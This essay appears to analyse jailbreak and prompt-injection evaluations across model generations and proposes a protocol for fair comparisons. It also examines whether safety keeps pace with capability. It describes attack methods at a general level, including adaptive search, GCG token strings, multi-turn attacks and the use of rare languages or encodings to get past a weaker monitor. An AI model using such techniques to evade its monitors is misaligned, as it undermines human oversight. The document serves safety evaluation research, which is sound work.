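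A p-value of 0.10 does not show that Gemma 3 was as safe as Gemma 2. The test with unchanged requests provides stronger statistical evidence because it compares 400 prompts per model instead of three runs. Gemma 2 gave about 21 harmful responses and Gemma 3 about 45. If the models were equally safe, a gap this large would appear by chance well under 1% of the time. Mitra did not publish this calculation, which assumes that the judge was equally accurate on both models.

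The decline from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 is therefore probably real for prompts like these. The evidence that Gemma 4 is safer than Gemma 2 is much weaker, because their adaptive results overlap (Gemma 4's runs ranged from 7.5% to 14.8%) and the two models did about equally well on the unchanged requests.

### Types of harm and model size

As in Chu and colleagues' experiment, the overall figure does not show the large differences between types of harm. The table gives the average of Mitra's three runs. "General harm" is HarmBench's category for harmful requests that do not fit its other categories.

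| Category | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Chemical and biological | 13.0% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| Copyright | 20.4% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Illegal activities | 9.3% | 21.3% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| General harm | 26.4% | 4.2% | 16.7% | 0.0% |
| Harassment | 5.6% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 1.9% |

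Cybercrime and misinformation account for essentially all of the rise from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. The average of the other five categories barely changed, from 13.4% to 13.3%. Gemma 4 is far safer than Gemma 2 on cybercrime but far less safe on misinformation.

Results for single categories also vary more by chance. Gemma 4's ASR for copyright was 2.8% in two of three runs and 69.4% in the other, so its average of 25.0% is not close to the result of any run.

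Size is another confound, because each Gemma model in the study is larger than the one before. If larger models resist attacks better, that could explain Gemma 4's low ASR without any improvement in how Google trains its models, but it could not explain why Gemma 3 did worse than the smaller Gemma 2. Mitra suggests that the addition of image input was responsible, but a different mix of training data could have had the same effect. Comparing models of similar size would help, and Gemma 3 also comes in a 27-billion-parameter version, which is much closer in size to the Gemma 4 model Mitra tested.

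### The model alone or the whole service

Mitra tested the Gemma models without filters, which is reasonable for models that anyone can download. Testing hosted models this way can bias a comparison against the newer generation. For example, tests of GPT-5.6 Sol alone leave out the filters that OpenAI strengthened around it.

Testing the whole service, including its filters, can hide a decline in the model's own safeguards. For example, the filter Llama Guard 3 hid the difference between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 when it screened documents in segments. Such a test shows how users' protection has changed, but not whether the change came from the model or the filters.

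Comparisons also depend on how refusals are counted. Franco received an actual reply to 91.0% of attempts on Opus 4.8 but only 56.1% on Fable 5. Among attempts that got a reply, adaptive search succeeded about equally often on both models, at 10.1% on Opus 4.8 and 9.7% on Fable 5. Fable 5's better overall score under adaptive search therefore came mostly from replying less often. Leaving out the unanswered attempts would understate Fable 5's protection, because withholding a reply does protect against a harmful request.

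### A minimum protocol

A fair comparison of two generations would need at least the following:

1. Test both models with the same settings, and allow the same number of tries per request. Llama 2's ASR went from 0% to 50% when the number of responses rose from one to 100.
2. Use a fixed set of unpublished prompts that nobody developed on either model, and also run a fresh adaptive search on each. Attacks found on Gemma 2 would have made Gemma 3 look safer when it was probably less safe.
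3. Attack both models with the same program and the same attacking model. If a better attacker becomes available, rerun the test on the old model. Franco did not do this for Fable 5, so the size of Fable 5.1's decline is uncertain.
4. Define success before testing, and report refusals, harmless answers and harmful answers separately. Non-refusals alone made Gemma 2 look like a large improvement on Gemma 1.
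5. Have the same people label a random sample of each model's responses, including some that the judge called harmless, without knowing which model wrote them. Then correct each model's rate for the judge's errors. Otherwise two equally safe models can appear 14 points apart. The same check would show whether the classifier in Chu and colleagues' experiment treated GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 alike.
6. Run any randomised search at least five times on each model, and publish every result. With three runs, even a complete separation gives a p-value of 0.10.
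7. Report each type of harm separately. Gemma 4 was much better than Gemma 2 on cybercrime and much worse on misinformation.
8. Compare models of similar size, or test several sizes from each generation. Mitra's newest model had more than four times as many parameters as the oldest.
9. Include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, so that a model cannot get a good score just by refusing more, as Fable 5 may have done.
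10. For hosted models, test the model with and without its filters where the developer allows it, and record the date and version of both. Otherwise a stronger filter can hide a weaker model, or a test of the model alone can miss a stronger service.

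## Whether safety gains track capability gains

Even a fair comparison of two generations does not explain why one of them did better. One possible reason is capability, since a model that understands requests better may also be better at noticing harmful ones. People who expect safety to rise with capability may mean any of three things:

- More capable models tend to get better safety scores.
- Making a model more capable makes it safer, even if its developer does no extra safety work.
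- Safeguards improve at least as fast as the harm that a model could do.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. If the companies that build the most capable models also spend the most on safeguards, capability and safety scores will rise together even if neither affects the other. Safety scores can also improve while expected harm grows.

Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model, 20 of them succeed, and each does one unit of damage. The successor's safeguards fail half as often, so only ten people succeed. But the successor is also more capable, and each of the ten does three units of damage. The number of failures has halved, while the total damage has risen from 20 units to 30. In general:

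expected harm = attempts × share that succeed × damage per success

If the damage per successful attempt triples, the share of attempts that succeed has to fall to a third of its previous level just to keep the expected harm the same.

### A capability score and its correlation with safety

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure how closely safety scores follow capability. Many of its authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

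Their method had four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. This gave them a table B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.
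3. They used principal component analysis to find the weighting of the benchmarks, PC₁, that best separates the models. The capability score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ.
4. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

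The single capability score captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' benchmark results. Llama 3 70B scored 4.58, Llama 2 7B scored −1.86, and Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. A safety benchmark that correlates about as strongly with them therefore adds little information beyond how capable a model is. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low.

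The table shows some of their main results. They reversed scores where necessary, so that a higher score always means a safer model.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what is ethical | ETHICS | 0.822 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.812 |
| Understanding deliberately tricky sentences | ANLI | 0.815 |
| Understanding text with typos and swapped words | AdvGLUE | 0.655 |
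| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.314 |
| Resisting jailbreaks that a language model rewrites and refines | TAP | −0.428 |
| Resisting strings of characters chosen by an algorithm | GCG | −0.284 |
| Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.668 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biology | −0.875 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for chemical weapons | WMDP, chemistry | −0.811 |
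| Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | WMDP, cyber | −0.860 |

About half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. On some of them, greater capability probably does cause better scores. The correlation between capability and TruthfulQA scores was still 0.697 among base models, which developers have not yet fine-tuned to chat or to refuse requests, so differences in safety training cannot explain it.

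TruthfulQA tests whether a model gives correct answers. Developers can mistake that ability for safety when they report results on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Some BBQ questions are ambiguous because they leave out the information needed to answer them, so a model that picks an answer is probably relying on a stereotype. Others include the information, so the model only has to read carefully. The correlation with capability was −0.373 for the ambiguous questions and 0.768 for the others. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting performance on the second kind as a safety result.

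### Static and dynamic robustness

Ren and colleagues found that capability was closely related to "static" robustness but not to "dynamic" robustness. Static tests such as ANLI and AdvGLUE consist of fixed questions that are hard to understand. Dynamic attacks such as TAP and GCG search for a prompt that makes the model misbehave.

The difference makes sense because a model that reads well can cope with typos, while a jailbreak tests whether the model will refuse. The deliberate errors in AdvGLUE barely changed the correlation with capability, which was 0.655 for AdvGLUE and 0.617 for the ordinary language tests on which it is based.

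The correlations for jailbreaks are all negative, which suggests that the more capable models were slightly easier to break. This evidence is weak because, with 26 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.39 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only the one for TAP exceeds that threshold. Several models also came from the same families, so the 26 are not independent.

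"Dynamic" is a slightly misleading name for these tests too, because Ren and colleagues reused HarmBench attacks developed on other models instead of searching for new ones on each model. Mitra's experiments with Gemma showed how much weaker attacks become when replayed on a different model, so a fresh search might have produced different correlations.

The strong negative correlations for weapons knowledge are almost inevitable. WMDP consists of questions about biology, chemistry and computer security, so a model that knows more about these subjects will answer more questions correctly. The results show that more capable models could do more harm if their safeguards failed, but they don't show that those safeguards fail more often.

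### What later tests found

The UK government's testers had a better opportunity to look for a link, because the competition they ran with Gray Swan AI had people attack each model. Davies presented an R² of 0.097, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. Ren and colleagues found an equally strong correlation for human-written jailbreaks, but in the opposite direction. Together, these results suggest that capability has no reliable relationship with resistance to jailbreaks.

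The UK AI Security Institute has not seen strong evidence that more capable systems are more resilient even without extra safeguards, though it says it might have expected this. It also describes how capability can help attackers. If the main model understands a rare language or an encoding that the weaker monitoring model doesn't, an attacker can use that language or encoding to hold a conversation the monitor cannot follow.

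Tests by Cisco show that the relationship can also depend on whether an attack uses a single prompt or several messages. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco tested 15 closed models with both kinds of attack. About 18% of the single prompts and 73% of the longer attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, a small and inexpensive model, had the lowest rate for the longer attacks, at about 8%, even though it did relatively badly on single prompts.

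Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, compared more than 50 models on its Phare benchmark. Giskard's *In-depth Analysis* concludes that newer and more capable models are generally safer, although resistance to jailbreaks that use encoded text and performance on misinformation have stagnated from one generation to the next. But the trend lines shown alongside the general conclusion explain almost none of the variation between models, with an R² of 0.00 for release date and 0.01 for how highly people rate a model's answers.

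Chu and colleagues' main experiment also shows no clear relationship between capability and in-content harm. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were by far the most capable of the nine models tested, yet the much weaker Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma produced far fewer harmful responses. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna, also weak by current standards, produced more.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026 and compares safety with capability directly by plotting the results against its existing Intelligence Index. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) lists five safety evaluations. Four are adapted from the public benchmarks FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The company developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques.

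The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers. Artificial Analysis gives the first share more weight because harms such as cyberattacks, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction are severe.

Results from *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) show how much the weighting can matter. The researchers wrote 1,010 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, and paired each with a harmless version. They scored models from 0 to 100 for risk and for over-refusal, where lower is better. The last two columns of the table are averages of these scores after subtracting each from 100.

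| Model | Risk | Over-refusal | Average, equal weights | Average, risk weighted three to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 | 86.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 | 66.2 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 | 60.9 | 41.4 |

o1 ranks first with equal weights, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first with the heavier weight on risk. These averages only illustrate the problem, because a risk score is not a refusal rate and Artificial Analysis may use a different weighting. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the two newest models in the table, rank last with either weighting. They refused almost no harmless requests but were far more willing than the other models to help with harmful ones.

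Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, with any filters those services apply. It runs open-weight models on its own computers without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to imitate a determined attacker, who would use a closed model as it comes and remove the filters from an open one.

A chart of safety against intelligence is hard to interpret when it combines closed and open-weight models. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the most capable closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 on the Intelligence Index in October 2026, while the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. Suppose every closed model scored 90 for safety because of its filters and every open-weight model scored 60. The chart would show safety rising with intelligence, even if intelligence made no difference within either group. A fairer test would measure the trend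 separately for closed and open-weight models.

Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that in Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, planted instructions changed the behaviour of Kimi K3.1 Pro in 64.7% of attacks and that of Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3%. Argon scored 50 on the Intelligence Index and Kimi scored 46, so the difference in intelligence may explain little of the difference in attack success.

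The Safety Index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. Artificial Analysis deliberately left out subjects where the right response is a matter of judgement, such as manipulation and political bias. Like FAR.AI's leaderboard, the index tests harmful requests, not ordinary tasks that involve harmful documents.

### Successors that became more capable

Comparing a model with its successor removes some differences between developers. The security vendor F5 ranks models by how well they resist common jailbreaks and prompt injections. The top ten of its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* includes two pairs of Claude models that allow this comparison. The last column gives a percentage that appears to measure general performance.

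| Older → newer model | Security score (higher is better) | Apparent performance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 → Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.00 → 91.78 | 23.2% → 56.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 → Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.05 → 92.00 | 50.8% → 57.6% |

Both successors seem to be more capable and slightly less secure. But Sonnet 5 had the highest security score on the list, so its successor was likely to score lower. The change for Opus is small enough that it could be chance, and F5 labels Opus 5.5, but not Opus 5, as a reasoning model, so the test settings may have differed. The top ten also leaves out any family whose older model scored badly, and those families would show the largest improvements.

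Chu and colleagues suggest a link between performance and risk in three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The better a version performed, the more harmful responses it gave.

Three versions are too few to establish that performance and risk are related. If they were unrelated, their rankings would still match by chance one time in six, because three items can be ordered in six ways. The two riskiest versions also differ by only 0.054 harmful responses per text, and if they swapped places, the rankings would no longer match.

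Larger increases in capability do not consistently make models less safe. GPT-4 Turbo was more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo and gave fewer than half as many harmful responses. Llama 3 also did better on safety than Llama 2 and was more capable. Its smallest version scores 1.10 on the capability scale that Ren and colleagues used, compared with −1.86 for Llama 2's. But GPT-5.2 was more capable than GPT-4 Turbo and did worse on safety. The remark about GPT-3.5 Turbo is therefore a reason to test more versions, not evidence that better performance makes a model riskier.

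### Does making a model larger make it more robust?

To find out whether capability causes safety, researchers need to change only a model's capability. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (FAR.AI, 2024) came close to this by using the Pythia models, which share the same training data and differ mainly in size.

FAR.AI's researchers fine-tuned the models for simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email was spam or whether a film review was positive. They then attacked the models by adding ten tokens to the end of the text. One attack chose the tokens at random, while the other, GCG, repeatedly replaced one token with whichever pushed the model furthest towards the wrong answer. An attack succeeded if the model misclassified the text.

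Among models not trained against attacks, larger ones were only slightly more robust on average. Chance differences in training sometimes mattered more than making a model ten times larger.

The researchers then trained models with between 7 million and 1 billion parameters to resist the attacks. The training data started with 2,000 ordinary examples. In each round, the researchers attacked the model and added 200 of the attacked examples, correctly labeled. The larger models learned faster and ended up more robust.

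The larger models also resisted attacks stronger than those they were trained on better than the smaller models did. On film reviews, the researchers trained the models against a GCG attack with 10 steps and tested them against one with 30. After ten rounds of training, the 30-step attack fooled the smaller models about half the time and the larger ones less than 20% of the time. When the researchers trained with random tokens and tested with GCG, only the larger models clearly benefited.

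Size helped mainly when the developer also did safety work, which would explain why there is evidence for crediting both capability and investment. In *Cross-Task Defense*, Llama 2 likewise lost much less usefulness than Llama 1 when it learned to refuse harmful documents, but it had to be shown examples.

This may not apply to current models. The version of Gemma 4 that Mitra tested has about 30 times as many parameters as the largest model that FAR.AI trained to resist attacks. Labelling spam also doesn't involve deciding whether to help someone. And each round of training costs more for a larger model, so a small model might catch up if its developer spent as much on training it.

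Cisco tested Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, 88% of attacks spread over several messages succeeded. Help Net Security reports that switching reasoning on cut this rate roughly in half, by more than 40 percentage points. Nothing else about the model had to change, so this is good evidence that reasoning before answering can make a model safer. But capability alone may not explain the drop, since xAI could have trained the model to consider safety when it reasons.

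### Better recognition against fuller answers

Capability can push the rate of harmful output in both directions, and a simple model helps to show when each effect wins. Let r be the chance that a model recognises harmful material, q the chance that it refuses once it has recognised it, and u the chance that an answer is good enough to be harmful. If the model never refuses material that it thinks is harmless, then:

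harmful rate = (1 − rq) × u

A new model can recognise harmful requests more often than its predecessor and still produce more harmful answers, because more of the answers it gives are usable. In a hypothetical example, the old model recognises 60% of harmful requests, refuses 90% of those it recognises, and gives a usable answer to 30% of the requests it does not refuse. It therefore gives usable answers to (1 − 0.6 × 0.9) × 0.3, or about 14%, of harmful requests. The new model recognises 80% and refuses just as reliably, but 60% of its answers are usable, so its rate is (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) × 0.6, or about 17%.

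This is most likely with difficult tasks, such as planning a cyberattack, where older models often complied but gave poor answers. But older models already translated short texts well, so u was close to 1 for that task and had little room to rise. If capability mainly improved recognition, newer models should produce clearly fewer harmful translations.

Safety fell as capability rose in the available comparison, where GPT-5.2 translated more hateful passages than GPT-4 Turbo with the same filter screening whole documents. As the more capable model, GPT-5.2 is probably no worse at recognising hate, so it is probably less likely to check for it or to refuse when it finds it. Both behaviours depend on how OpenAI trained the model and what its policy allows.

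Ren and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Capable models did well on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can identify what is right, but worse on sycophancy, which tests whether it goes along with the user. A model can identify a leaflet as hateful and still do what the user asks. The check-first experiment by Chu and colleagues also fits this explanation, since even older models could often recognise hateful text when instructed to look for it.

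Making a model safer can also reduce its capability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes recent research in which gains in safety reduced accuracy. A developer that wants the most capable model may therefore choose weaker safeguards. Safety would then fall as capability rises, even though capability itself does not make a model unsafe.

### Do safeguards keep pace with the possible harm?

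There is good evidence that the harm language models could cause has grown. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found that the best models could complete half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from less than 9% two years earlier. In one of its biology studies, people without expertise who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who used only the internet.

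The institute also estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete was doubling at least every eight months. If the damage from a successful misuse also doubled every eight months, it would be eight times as large after two years, and the share of attempts that succeed would have to fall to an eighth of its starting level to compensate. The damage could grow much faster or slower than that, because a task that takes an expert twice as long is not necessarily twice as harmful.

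The roughly fortyfold rise in the time needed to jailbreak the institute's Model B does not show whether safeguards are keeping pace with capabilities, because hours of expert work cannot be compared with amounts of damage. To find out, researchers would need to know how many people try to misuse models, how many succeed and what they then do. Stanford HAI finds that reports of AI incidents are increasing, but that may partly reflect wider use and more attention from journalists.

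The total harm also depends on the least protected model capable of the task. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that an attacker refused by one model can take the same request to another. At the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute put open-weight models four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap held, a dangerous ability that one company guarded well would be available without filters less than a year later. The gap on the Intelligence Index was 12 points in October 2026, up from 3 points on the index's previous version, which suggests that the delay may have grown since.

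Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks companies have stopped trying to match safeguards to capability. He argues in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that they have backed away from promises to release new systems only with appropriate safety measures. He is judging the companies' commitments rather than measuring their safeguards, but his view suggests that safeguards will not necessarily improve as capability does.

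As models become more capable, the damage per failure probably grows more slowly when they only translate or summarise harmful text than when they write it. Most of the harm in a translated leaflet comes from the original, and a better model can add little beyond a more fluent translation. If newer models refused such translations more often, the total harm from them would probably fall unless many more people requested them.

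The damage from harmful responses can grow much faster with capability when a model adds material of its own. An older model asked to extend a set of weapons instructions might have produced nonsense, while a more capable one might supply a step that works. Even if the newer model gave half as many such responses, the public could be in more danger than before.
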